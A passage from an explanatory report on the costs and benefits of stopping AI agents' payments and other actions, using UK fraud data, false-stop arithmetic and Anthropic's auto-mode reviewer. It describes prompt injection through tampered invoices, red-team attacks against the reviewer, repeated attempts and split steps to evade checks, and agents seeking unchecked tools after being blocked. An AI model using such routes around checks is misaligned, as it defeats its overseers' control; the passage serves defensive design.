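The British payment rules leave an important gap. They cover individuals, charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, so if the bookkeeper's company is larger, it probably bears the loss itself. Even a smaller company might have difficulty claiming, because the rules say an APP scam involves deceiving a consumer into authorising a payment. If a hidden instruction makes an agent pay the wrong account, the criminal has deceived the agent, and the bookkeeper may never have seen the false details, so a bank could argue that this isn't an APP scam. She could argue that she never authorised the payment, in which case other refund rules might apply, but the bank might reply that she had given the agent access to the account.

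No equivalent scheme covers deleted data. The company that runs the agent usually bears the loss, because software suppliers' standard contracts limit their liability, often to the fees the customer has paid. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation if a defective product destroys their data, such as family photographs, but not if they use that data professionally. A company that loses its customer database can't claim under the directive.

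Payment protocols for agents can help establish what happened. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025 and designed mainly for shopping, uses signed records called mandates. One records what the user asked the agent to buy and within what limits. Another records the exact items and price. A third shows the payment network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

These records could show that an agent exceeded a spending limit, but they don't establish who should pay. *Whispers of Wealth* showed that a valid signature doesn't prove that the user wanted the payment, and without further evidence the signature mostly helps whoever wants to blame the user. A company should therefore also record what the approval screen showed, where the account number came from, which checks ran, and what each one found.

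Inside a company, the team that sets the agent's permissions should pay from its own budget for both the agent's mistakes and the staff time wasted by false stops. If the team paid only for harmful actions, it could protect its budget by stopping almost everything.

### What an operator should track

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Losses | By the date of the action, including only errors found within 90 days; separately, by the date someone found them |
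| Incidents | The number of harmful actions that took effect, including those that caused no financial loss |
| Misses | The share of planted test actions that got through, for each kind of harm |
| False stops | The share of legitimate actions that the software interrupted, and how long each waited |
| Time to discovery | Days between the action and the moment someone noticed the harm |
| Unchecked actions | The share of consequential actions that bypassed the checks or ran with them switched off |
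| Recovery | The share of losses that the company got back |
| Cost | Staff time and software spent on running the checks |

Recording both when an error happened and when it was found avoids the confusion between the Frontier Economics and UK Finance figures. Suppose the agent enters a wrong account number in March and someone finds it in August. The company counts the loss in March to measure whether its stops are working, and in August to work out how much it must pay out that month. The 90-day limit would exclude this error from comparisons between quarters, so the company should also track whether late discoveries are becoming more common.

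If a small company pays 60 invoices a month and criminals tamper with one in 2,000, it has about a 70% chance of receiving no tampered invoice in a year. A year without losses is therefore weak evidence that the stops work. The company can learn more by planting 50 altered invoices and counting how many get through.

A larger operator can introduce a new stop for half its teams, chosen at random, three months before the rest, which the British regulator couldn't do. If losses fall equally in both halves, the stop probably isn't the reason. The operator shouldn't start with the teams that had the worst quarter and credit the stop with their recovery, because many of them would have improved anyway.

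### Loosening stops in stages

A company also needs a way to decide when an agent has earned less supervision. It could reduce supervision in three stages, with a person first approving every action, then reviewing actions afterwards, and finally checking only a sample.

The table applies this to the bookkeeper's agent when it pays accounts the company already trusts. Supervision depends on how many payments the bookkeeper has reviewed, so a quiet month doesn't count as evidence of safety. Restricting the agent to trusted accounts also limits the harm from any single mistake.

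| Payments to trusted accounts | Supervision |
|---|---|
| First 100 | The bookkeeper approves each payment |
| Up to 500 | She checks each payment the next working day, and the software limits the daily total |
| After 500 | She checks a random weekly sample and every unusual amount |

At 60 payments a month, the first stage would last less than two months and the second nearly seven more. If the bookkeeper finds no errors in the first 100 payments, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 payments without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for small payments to known suppliers, but not for actions that could ruin the company.

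Sampling also finds problems slowly. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes to supplier records each week, two of them wrong, and someone checks 20 at random. The check has about a 19% chance of finding an error in one week, and about a 65% chance over five weeks. Sampling is therefore suitable only for mistakes the company can still correct after several weeks.

An attacker can also wait until supervision loosens. A hundred genuine invoices test how the agent handles ordinary work but not how it responds to a planted instruction, so the company should include altered invoices at every stage. The company should return to the first stage if errors exceed a preset limit, the supplier changes the model, or the agent gets a new tool. It should keep holding payments to new accounts however many routine payments the agent gets right, because those successes are little evidence that the agent can recognise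 a false account number.

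## Counting the legitimate work that is lost

A company finds out about a stolen payment when the real supplier asks for its money, but it may never learn that the bookkeeper put a genuine invoice aside after a warning and forgot it, or that she has since switched the warnings off. Stops cause four kinds of problems, and a company should count them separately because they need different remedies.

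| Cost | In the invoice example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The printing firm gets its £4,200 on Monday instead of Thursday | Hours between the stop and the release |
| Abandonment | The bookkeeper sees a warning, puts the invoice aside and never returns to it | Legitimate actions that nobody completed within a week |
| Wrong blocks | The software rejects an account number that really is the firm's | Rejections that someone later found to be mistaken |
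| Switching off | She turns on automatic approval to get through the month's bills | Consequential actions that ran without a check |

Interruptions such as warnings take time, but they can also stop people from completing legitimate work, which measuring time alone would miss. In the banking-app experiment, Akesson and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people spent on the eight versions of the app, which averaged about seven minutes per task. Yet the share of legitimate payments that people completed ranged from 37% to 67% across the versions.

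### Why most stops are false

Suppose a large company's agents propose 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A check catches 89% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Anthropic reported the same catch rate for its automated reviewer and a slightly lower rate of false stops.

The check stops 89 harmful actions and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of its stops are correct. The table shows what happens if the company improves the check or uses it on fewer actions.

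| Version | Correct stops | False stops | Share of stops that are correct | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 89 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 11 |
| Catches every harmful action | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Wrongly flags 0.05% instead of 0.5% | 89 | 500 | 15% | 11 |
| Original check, used only on 20,000 riskier actions that include 80 of the harmful ones | 71 | 100 | 42% | 29 |

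As with refusals, the share of stops that are correct depends mostly on how often the check stops legitimate actions, and catching every harmful action hardly changes it. Checking only riskier actions also raises this share, but then the 20 harmful actions outside that group go through unchecked.

A high ratio of false alarms to correct stops does more damage if a person has to respond to each stop. At 56 to 1, that person would soon develop approval fatigue.

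Scams are also a very small share of bank payments. In evidence to the Treasury based on 2021 data, UK Finance put scams at one in 10,188 Faster Payments and said that banks' systems raise alerts on 0.04% to 0.2% of payments. That is roughly four to 20 alerts for every payment that turned out to be a scam. The share of correct alerts could be higher than this suggests, because UK Finance doesn't collect figures on the scams that banks prevented.

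### When a stop is worth its cost

A check that is usually wrong when it stops an action can still be worth having if the harm it could prevent is large and interrupting legitimate work does little damage. A short calculation gives the break-even point.

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, and L the loss if it goes ahead. Let e be the chance that the stop prevents the loss, and c the cost of interrupting a legitimate action. Stopping the action saves peL on average and costs (1 − p)c on average. It is worthwhile if

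peL > (1 − p)c.

Adding pc to both sides gives p(eL + c) > c, so the company should stop the action when

p > c / (eL + c).

Suppose a harmful action would cost £2,000 and a false stop costs £5, the price of ten minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour. A block that always works has an e of 1, so the company should block the action if the chance of harm exceeds 0.25%, or one in 401. A prompt shown to a tired user is much less effective. If e is 0.136, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, the company should show the prompt only if the chance of harm exceeds 1.8%, or about one in 55.

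This comparison is biased against prompts, because answering one usually takes seconds, while an employee may need half an hour to get a wrong block lifted. The table gives each a different weight.

| Response | Chance that it prevents the loss (e) | Cost of a false stop (c) | Use it if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 | £5 | 0.25% |
| Prompt to a tired user | 0.136 | £5 | 1.8% |
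| Block that takes longer to lift | 1 | £20 | 1.0% |
| Prompt that takes a minute | 0.136 | £0.50 | 0.18% |

If the last two rows are the only options, the company should let an action through when the chance of harm is below 0.18%. Above that, a prompt is better than doing nothing. Above about 1.1%, a block is better than a prompt, because the extra loss it prevents outweighs its extra cost.

If a false block costs £5, the rule also favours blocking everything flagged by the check that is right only 1.7% of the time. Doing so prevents £178,000 of losses at a cost of £25,000, and would still be worthwhile if each false block cost £35. Sending every flag to a tired user instead would prevent only about £24,000 of losses and, at £5 per false alarm, cost slightly more than that in staff time.

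In practice, e isn't fixed. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a long session, which raises the break-even chance of harm for the £0.50 prompt from 0.15% to 0.5%. Each extra prompt makes later prompts less useful, and the rule doesn't account for this if the company applies it to one action at a time. For a block, e can also fall below 1, because an agent may find another way to do the same damage.

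The rule treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a larger chance of a smaller loss if the average loss is the same. A company that could go bankrupt from a single loss should therefore stop actions at a lower chance of harm than the rule gives.

The cost of a false stop also varies with the action. Suppose the agent proposes to pay £40,000 in wages on payday, and paying staff a day late would cost the company £1,000 in complaints and bank charges. The company should hold the payment only if the chance of harm exceeds 2.4%. For a £4,200 invoice that isn't due for two weeks, a false stop might cost £5, so a hold is worthwhile if the chance of harm is little more than 0.1%. A rule based only on the amount would treat the wages more strictly, although the invoice is the better one to delay.

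### Legitimate payments lost for each fraud prevented

The most effective version of the banking app cut fraudulent payments by 18 percentage points and legitimate ones by 7. In the experiment, one payment in three was fraudulent, so the app prevented less than one legitimate payment for each fraudulent one.

Fraud is much rarer in real life. Suppose customers start 100,000 payments and 100 of them are fraudulent. The app would prevent 18 of the frauds, but it would also lose about 7,000 of the 99,900 legitimate payments, or about 390 for each fraud prevented.

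That is probably near the upper end for this fraud rate, because the forewarned participants were probably more cautious than real customers. Real customers can also save a payment, check it and make it the next day, so some of the 390 payments would be delayed rather than lost.

The field test on real Alipay payments supports a lower number. The more effective of the new warnings stopped about 38 additional safe payments for each additional fraud it prevented. Fraud was more common in that test, at about one payment in 400. If the rate had been one in 1,000, the same warning would have stopped roughly 90 additional safe payments for each additional fraud prevented.

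But a fraud rate of one in 1,000 is about ten times the rate for all Faster Payments. If a bank showed the experimental screens on every payment, the same calculation would give nearly 4,000 lost legitimate payments per fraud. If it showed them only on payments with a fraud rate of one in 20, the figure would be about seven. Choosing which payments to interrupt therefore affects the result far more than any likely improvement in the screen.

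The targeting doesn't have to be perfect. Some participants used a version of the app that assessed every payment's risk correctly, and others used one that sometimes treated legitimate payments as risky. People completed about 3 percentage points more legitimate payments with the accurate version, and the share of fraudulent payments did not differ significantly between the versions.

Some groups lose more legitimate payments than others. Across the experiment, participants aged 65 or over were 3 percentage points less likely than those aged 18 to 24 to make the fraudulent payment, but their completion rate for legitimate payments was 23 points lower. Limiting warnings to risky payments helped older and poorer participants most. A bank that looks only at averages could miss that its warnings are keeping older customers from paying their bills.

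### What British customers lost

Britain's efforts against scams have made payments more cumbersome, but nobody knows by how much. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had frozen more payments than ever, but none of the firms gave comparable figures on how many payments they held, how many of those were legitimate or how long customers waited.

The indirect evidence is fairly reassuring. In the first year of the reimbursement rules, the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% and their value by 8%, so customers didn't abandon the system. But use might have grown faster without the added checks, and total volume is too crude a measure to reveal lost legitimate payments, since alerts affect at most about one payment in 400.

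The Financial Ombudsman Service told Frontier Economics that it receives relatively few complaints about payment delays. In 2025 it received 31,300 fraud and scam complaints, about 20,000 of them from people who had authorised payments to scammers. But few people would complain to an ombudsman about a payment that arrived a day late, while someone who has lost their savings has a strong reason to. The low number of complaints is therefore better evidence that delays seldom cause serious harm than that delays are rare.

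Delays may harm business customers more. One firm told Frontier Economics that delays can disrupt wages, supply chains and property purchases, and that it felt caught between stopping fraud and keeping these customers happy. A consumer organisation described a woman with very limited mobility who depended on online banking, so a freeze was more than an inconvenience for her. Some firms expect the problem to ease as their systems improve. One said it held more payments after the rules began, but now resolves cases faster and stops fewer genuine payments.

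The rules' estimated net benefit of £17m to £29m a year is the reduction in scam losses minus firms' costs. It leaves out the time and trouble of customers whose genuine payments were stopped. If the rules caused an extra million false stops a year, an average cost of £17 to £29 per stop would cancel the benefit. The actual number of extra false stops could be far lower, but without data from the firms, we can't rule out one that high.

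When the government gave banks longer to hold payments, it also described the harm to legitimate payments without estimating its size. HM Treasury estimated that 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total, would trigger a fraud alert, and put the benefit to payment firms at £9.3m a year. The independent committee that reviewed the estimate asked how the government would monitor the risk to legitimate payments.

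An earlier draft put the alerts at 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error, and the benefit at £33.1m. The benefit depends so heavily on the number of alerts that a company making a similar case for its own stops should measure that number before promising savings. A company could also copy one remedy in the law, which lets small and medium-sized businesses opt out of the longer holds if their payment firm agrees. Businesses for which a late payment is especially costly can then choose to accept more risk.

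#### Payments that nobody resolved

A bank that counts the payments it stops may still not know what stopping them achieved. UK Finance describes one bank that, before the law changed, never held payments beyond the next business day. It resolved 62% of its alerts in time and returned the money to the customer's account in the other 38%. Customers resubmitted the payment in 8% of all alerts, and the bank didn't know what had happened in the remaining 30%.

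Some of those customers had probably escaped a scam. Others may have given up on an honest payment or sent the money through another bank. The bank would greatly overstate its success if it counted all of the 30% as prevented fraud, and understate its success if it counted them all as lost payments. To learn what happened, it could call a random sample of these customers a week later. Similarly, an agent operator can check whether someone completed a stopped task by other means.

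Another bank's figures suggest that most of the benefit of a hold comes early. Of the scams it confirmed after an alert, it resolved 92% the same day, and about 5% took longer than the next business day. Each extra day of holding the remaining payments is likely to find fewer scams, while honest customers keep waiting for their payments to go through. However, the slower cases may include the largest losses, since investment and romance scams often take the longest to resolve.

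UK Finance, which was campaigning for longer holds, estimated that they would affect far fewer payments than its own figures imply. It assumed that a tenth of alerts would lead to a longer hold and concluded that this would affect fewer than one payment in a million. But if 0.04% to 0.2% of payments trigger alerts, a tenth of those is between one payment in 25,000 and one in 5,000.

### Estimates from retailers and crypto firms

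The largest estimates of lost payments come from industries that want fewer checks. These estimates show how easily a count of stopped payments can become an inflated figure for lost business.

#### Card payments in the EU

EU rules known as strong customer authentication require many online shoppers to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. EuroCommerce's *Measuring the impact on Strong Customer Authentication in Europe* (2021), a letter from retail groups to the European Banking Authority, puts the failure rate for transactions at 31%, compared with 2% to 5% before the rules.

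CMSPI, a consultancy that advises merchants on payments, produced a similar estimate. It put the failure rate at 29%, with €90 billion of sales a year at risk, according to The Paypers' *CMSPI releases its SCA economic impact assessment for September 2021*.

A customer whose transaction fails may try again or use another card, so not every failure is a lost sale. Even when the sale is lost, the shop keeps the goods and loses only its profit. The failures also include declined payments, some of which may have been fraudulent. Most of these figures date from the introduction of the rules, when many shops and banks were still getting their systems to work.

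According to an earlier estimate in The Paypers' *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln*, 35% of transactions failed in tests of the main system for these checks. Customers abandoned 25% of transactions, compared with less than 10% without the system. The check added one to two minutes to a purchase. If these figures are right, most failures came from customers giving up, so a quicker check might have saved many sales without letting more fraud through.

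Later experience suggests that the early failure rates weren't inevitable. Forter (2026), which sells fraud-prevention software, reports that the large clothing retailer ASOS cut these checks by 83% and kept failure and abandonment to 3%. Vendors choose their best customers for such reports, so these results may not be typical.

The checks also had benefits that the retailers' figures leave out. The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank found that strong authentication remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for. Fraud in 2024 was about 0.002% of the value of payments, or €4.2 billion. That figure isn't comparable with the €90 billion of sales at risk, because it measures the fraud that remained, and the €90 billion measures sales rather than losses. A fair comparison would set the fraud that the checks prevented against the profit and time lost because of them, and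 neither side has published both numbers.

#### Transfers to crypto exchanges

British banks block or limit many transfers to crypto exchanges because scammers often use them. DL News' *UK crypto ‘debanking’ is getting worse, lobby group warns in damning report* reports an industry estimate that banks block or delay 40% of transfers to exchanges. One exchange reported close to £1 billion in declined transactions.

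The £1 billion estimate comes from a lobby group, the UK Cryptoasset Business Council, which surveyed ten large exchanges. DL News states that 80% of customers had reported blocked or limited transfers, but DIGIT reports that 80% of the exchanges had seen more customers with such problems. DIGIT's version would mean eight companies, all of which lose business when a bank blocks a transfer. The estimate may also count the same money several times if customers retried refused transfers.

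A customer survey gives some support to the claim that blocks are common. Quinn's *Are UK Banks Blocking Crypto Payments?* reports that two in five of 500 crypto investors had had a payment blocked or delayed. The trading platform IG, which commissioned the research, also has an interest in the result. The survey figure matches the lobby group's 40% only by coincidence, because it is a share of people and the lobby group's is a share of transfers. Someone who had one of 50 transfers delayed would be counted among the two in five.

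Many of the investors in IG's survey had changed banks as a result. When an honest customer leaves, the bank loses all of that customer's business, and the customer may choose a new bank because it checks less. Stopping a whole category of payments therefore risks driving away the people it was meant to protect, along with many who were never in danger.

### False stops in coding agents

An agent can usually recover from a false stop more easily than a bank customer can, because it normally tries again. If the retry takes 30 seconds of computing and nobody is waiting, it may cost a few pence. At 5p per false stop and a possible loss of £2,000, a block is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above one in 40,000.

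A false stop costs much more if the agent can't find another way to do the task. If a developer leaves an agent working overnight and a false stop ends the job at 20:00, she loses the whole night's work, which could easily be worth more than £100. A low average cost can hide a few expensive failures like this, so a company should keep a separate record of false stops that ended a task.

False stops also become likely in long sessions. At the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's March tests, a session with 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false stop if errors are independent. This may still be acceptable if each one requires only a retry.

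The same arithmetic weakens one of Anthropic's examples. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-stop rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a denial if they averaged only about 26 calls, even if no agent proposed anything harmful. To learn whether the denials were useful, Gusto would have to check how many in a sample were correct.

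### When users switch the check off

Users can avoid interruptions altogether by turning off permission checks, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with them off. Gusto adopted the automated reviewer because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off too.

Not all of these sessions were reckless. A developer who runs the agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it may reasonably decide that prompts waste time. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions ran on such machines.

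Users can also weaken the check gradually by adding rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a program that tidies code, is often sensible. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command, and that another 43% allow a general tool such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

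If these are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of users with rules, about 24% of all users have a very broad one. Either way, many users who believe they still have prompts have removed them for the most dangerous commands. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A company therefore has to judge a check by the share of harmful actions it catches across all sessions, including those where it is off. Suppose a strict check catches 95% of harmful actions while it is on, but its false stops lead users to switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If those sessions are as risky as the others, it catches 71% overall. A milder check that catches 89% while on, and stays on in 95% of sessions, catches 85% overall. The strict check would do better only if users switched it off in fewer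 than about 11% of sessions.

If the company removes the off switch, people under pressure to finish their work may use a different tool that the company doesn't monitor, much as the crypto investors changed banks. A better first step is to look at which prompts people answered just before they switched the check off. If most came from one harmless command, a narrow rule for that command could remove the reason for switching everything off. The company can also make the off setting expire at the end of the session and keep a few blocks, such as the one on paying new accounts, in place whatever the user chooses.

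### Whether fewer prompts increase output

Anthropic reports that, among business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If the prompts caused that difference, they would be preventing far more work than is lost in the few seconds it takes to answer each one.

Answering prompts could explain the whole gain only if it had taken up a fifth of people's working time, so that they produced the old output in the other 80%. At ten seconds per prompt, that is 576 prompts in an eight-hour day. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so the time spent answering them probably accounts for only part of the gain.

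More of it may come from agents no longer sitting idle. If a prompt appears at 12:05 and the developer is at lunch until 13:00, the agent waits 55 minutes for an answer that takes her ten seconds. A company can reduce this waiting without removing the check. The agent could continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or the software could collect several questions and ask them together before the developer leaves.

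But auto mode may not have caused the difference. As in the comparison of flagged sessions, people chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may already have been the heaviest users of agents. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

A count of pull requests is also a poor measure of useful work. An agent can split one change into three, or submit changes that someone later has to repair. At Adobe, one of the customers Anthropic describes, engineers review the agent's finished changes, so they may spend some of the time they save on prompts checking its work. A company that tries auto mode on randomly chosen teams should count the changes still in use a month later and the hours people spent reviewing and repairing them.

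## Preparing for attackers who change their methods

Fraudsters soon notice when a bank adds a check. One payment firm told Frontier Economics (2026) that after a system changes, "the fraudsters are there within a couple of days". A company that tests its stops only once will therefore probably overestimate how much harm they prevent a year later. But adapting takes effort, and attackers may lose some victims in the meantime, so a control can stay useful even after they adapt to it.

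### How fraudsters respond to bank checks

A fraudster can prepare the victim for the bank's questions by supplying a believable reason for the payment, or by warning that the bank will try to interfere. How often this happens is hard to know, because a successful lie goes undetected until the victim reports the scam. Firms told Frontier Economics that a manipulated customer may show none of the signs their software checks for. Their staff sometimes need several calls, lasting hours, to persuade a customer, and some customers still refuse to believe they are being deceived.

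Some criminals stay physically close to their victims. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their bank branch when the company demanded another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers.

Fraudsters can also use stories that the bank's checks don't test. If a criminal poses as the printing firm and supplies a new account number, Confirmation of Payee may reveal that the account belongs to someone else, but if a victim invests in a fake fund, the name on the account can match perfectly. UK Finance's figures show that losses on payments victims meant for a genuine payee fell from £198m in 2023 to £139m in 2025, while losses to payees who were dishonest from the start rose from £262m to £437m. Part of that rise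 comes from old investment scams that victims discovered late. For the bookkeeper, comparing an account number with the ledger protects payments to existing suppliers but does nothing about a new supplier that was fraudulent from the start.

Fraudsters also respond by asking for several smaller payments. Some firms told Frontier Economics that this happened after they tightened their checks on large payments. In Frontier Economics' sample, the average scam involved 1.7 payments, rising to 2 in July 2025. Based on UK Finance's totals, the average rose from 1.8 payments per case in 2023 to 2.1 in 2025. A change in the mix of scams accounts for only about a sixth of that increase. Advance fee scams, in which victims pay a charge or deposit for something that never arrives, contributed the most. Their average rose from 2.1 payments to 3.5.

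These figures only partly support the firms' account. If fraudsters had mainly been splitting the same sums into smaller pieces, the average payment should have shrunk, but in UK Finance's data it stayed at about £1,100. In Frontier Economics' data it fell only from £779 to £749. Many scams also start with small payments whatever the bank does. The Payment Systems Regulator's behavioural review explains that a victim who has doubts after a first payment may welcome fake evidence that the investment is doing well, and then send more.

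Finally, fraudsters can move to payments that banks check less carefully. Britain's refund rules don't cover transfers abroad, transfers between accounts at the same bank or payments to crypto exchanges, and Ramsey notes that they don't cover card payments either. A bank has less reason to stop a payment if it won't have to refund the victim. When UK Finance published its 2026 figures, the consumer body Which? pointed to the sharp increase in same-bank and international transfers.

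### How much fraud moved elsewhere

The table shows losses that the refund rules don't cover. The international and crypto figures are estimates by Frontier Economics, and the others come from UK Finance.

| Type of fraud | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments sent abroad by consumers | £21m | £60m |
| Scam payments to crypto exchanges | £59m | £153m |
| Scam payments within the same bank | £2.6m | £9.2m |
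| Payments the customer never authorised, such as purchases with stolen card details | £709m | £703m |

The increase in payments abroad looks the most like displacement. Losses had been fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, and the rules plausibly explain the change. They made British firms that receive scam money pay half the refund, which gave the firms more reason to close criminals' accounts and criminals more reason to use foreign ones.

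The timing fits this explanation less well. More than half of the increase came in 2024, but the refund rules began only in October of that year. UK Finance also counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so most of the payments behind the 2024 figure must have been made before the rules began. Firms were already tightening their checks by then, so some displacement could have begun early, but something else may also have been driving the increase. Better monitoring of outgoing payments probably also stopped some transfers abroad. International losses could therefore have been either lower or higher without the rules.

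The case for displacement is weaker for crypto. Losses were already growing before the regulator finalised the rules in December 2023, probably in part because more people were buying crypto. They grew faster while firms prepared for the rules, which fits displacement, but they have fallen slightly since the rules took effect, even though the number of scams has kept rising. The estimate is rough because Frontier Economics scaled it up from 13 firms and had to leave one firm with unusually high losses out of the scaling. Frontier Economics also gives the increase as £106m in one place, although its annual figures imply £94m.

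We can't directly subtract these increases from the fall in covered scams. The 21% fall, worth £73m a year, is based on when victims paid, while the international and crypto figures are based on when victims claimed or banks closed their cases. Some of the losses in the 2025 figures therefore probably predate the rules.

Even so, the figures allow a rough test. If the rules caused the whole £39m increase in international losses, covered and international losses together still fell by £34m. Adding the crypto increase would give a £60m rise but count many losses twice, because most firms had already included crypto scams in the data behind the £73m fall. Crypto losses would cancel the £34m fall only if more than a third of their increase was both caused by the rules and missing from that data. This seems unlikely, because Frontier Economics says only a few firms left crypto scams out.

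Scam counts show the same pattern. Frontier Economics estimates that covered scams fell by 34,800 a year, while international scams rose by 8,700. The 8,700 figure probably overstates the increase, because it seems to come from UK Finance's count of payments, and one scam can involve several payments.

Looking at a single alternative can also be misleading. Unauthorised fraud as a whole hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, because card fraud rose by £44m while criminals who broke into people's online, mobile and telephone banking took £47m less. The card figure alone could suggest that criminals had switched to cards.

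Scam losses therefore probably fell overall, though by less than £73m. Nobody can yet say how much less, partly because victims of slow scams are still coming forward. The PSR, which has an interest in showing that its rules work, accepts that criminals are adapting.

### What criminology adds

Most people Frontier Economics interviewed thought at least some of the fraud had moved. One compared fraud to a balloon that bulges somewhere else when you squeeze it. Criminologists have tested this idea for decades, mainly on crimes such as burglary and car theft, and have found that it describes crime poorly.

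In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had changed outside the measure's intended reach. Crime had moved to another place, time, target or method in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell where the measure didn't apply, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the amount prevented, and the amount that moved was usually smaller.

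A control can also reduce crime it doesn't target, an effect called diffusion of benefits, because offenders don't know exactly where the control ends. Banks may have seen a similar effect for a different reason. Many firms told Frontier Economics that the monitoring they bought to stop refundable scams also helped them catch other fraud. Several others, mostly smaller ones, said the work on refundable scams had taken staff away from tackling other kinds of fraud.

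These averages may be too optimistic for online crime. A burglar who gives up on one street has to learn another, while a fraudster may only have to give the next victim a different account number. Frontier Economics cites a study by Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller (2025) of 1.19 million posts on underground forums, which found that criminals discussed ways around anti-fraud technology more after firms introduced it. The posts don't show that these methods worked. Changing methods can also lose the fraudster some victims, since a person who would make an ordinary bank transfer may be unwilling to open a crypto account.

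The research undermines the argument that controls are pointless because criminals will always find another way, but it gives a company no reason to assume that displacement will be small in its own case. When the company adds a stop to one tool, it should record how often agents use the alternatives before and after. If the payment tool starts holding payments to new accounts and company card purchases double the next month, the stop has probably moved some of the risk to the cards.

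### How this applies to agents

All three responses have counterparts for agents. An attacker may deceive the user into approving a harmful action, a harmful task may be spread over steps that each look acceptable, or the agent may use an unchecked tool in place of a checked one.

Methods could change faster with AI agents than in bank fraud. A fraudster has to persuade another person to take a new route, which can take days, but an agent may look for one within seconds of being blocked. It may do so even with no attacker involved, as Anthropic's incident reports show. Attackers can also study a widely sold agent without alerting any particular company that uses it, whereas a bank at least sees the failed attempts against its own customers.

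A company has some advantages over a bank. It can remove a tool from its agents altogether, whereas a bank can't tell its customers which tools to use. It can also record every action its agents take and replay the record later, while a bank sees only the payment and very little of the conversation that led to it.

### Testing with attacks the developer hasn't seen

Developers can look for weaknesses before criminals do by hiring people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic did this with auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions. For two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

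Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with advice on fixing the weaknesses. Anthropic's main fix was to give the reviewer more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code project was public and whether it contained unsaved work. When Apollo tested the reviewer again, it missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%.

That figure alone could be misleading because it includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, and a developer can teach a reviewer to recognise known attacks without making it better at catching new ones. Apollo had therefore kept back a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On this set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

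Suppose the held-out set had 1,000 attacks and the original reviewer missed 120. The improved reviewer would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the original caught, for a total of about 78 misses. The miss rate would fall from 12% to about 8%, so most of the improvement would carry over to attacks the developer had never seen. This would be good evidence that the added information helped in general.

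The 18 new misses also matter because an attacker who failed last month could succeed with the same attack after an update that improved the reviewer overall. A company should therefore keep its old test attacks and run them again whenever the model, the reviewer or the rules change.

The test has limits. The held-out attacks came from the same company during the same short project, so they may resemble the ones Anthropic saw. Anthropic doesn't report whether the improved reviewer stopped more legitimate actions, or describe a further round in which Apollo designed new attacks against it, as a determined criminal would. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

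Limiting repeated attempts can help more than improving the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 12% of harmful actions, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 72% chance of getting at least one through. Lowering the miss rate to 7% reduces that chance to about 52%, and also allowing only three attempts reduces it to about 20%. The company should count failed attempts across all its agents, because three blocked actions at each of ten agents may be one attacker trying 30 times.

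### Adding up small steps

The running total suggested earlier for payments just below the approval limit also works against outside attackers, and it can count records or deletions as well as money.

The total has to cover a long enough period to include a scam's early payments. UK Finance warns that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. A check that compares each payment with only the last few would come to treat the scam as normal. The total should start with the first payment to an account and, like the hold on new accounts, continue until someone has confirmed the account with the supplier.

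Keeping a separate total for each recipient can also fail, because criminals change accounts. One small payment firm told Frontier Economics that it blocks suspected fraudsters but they come back through accounts at other firms, a process it called "endless". A company can limit this problem by also capping the combined total its agents pay to all new accounts. If it normally pays new suppliers about £6,000 a month, it might set a monthly cap of £10,000 and have someone review anything above that.

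Random checks help catch fraud in payments below the limit. If the software holds 5% of small payments to new accounts at random, a fraudster who splits the money into ten such payments faces a 40% chance that the software will hold at least one. Each extra payment raises the chance of a check, while 95% of legitimate small payments to new accounts go through without a wait.

Banks offer little guidance on how well running totals work. Their monitoring software often takes earlier payments into account, but the case studies Frontier Economics presents don't isolate the effect of a cumulative limit. One bank reported that the value of the fraud it detected rose by about 55% in the month it upgraded an outside company's scoring model. Part of that increase could have come from criminals attempting more fraud that month.

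### Covering every route

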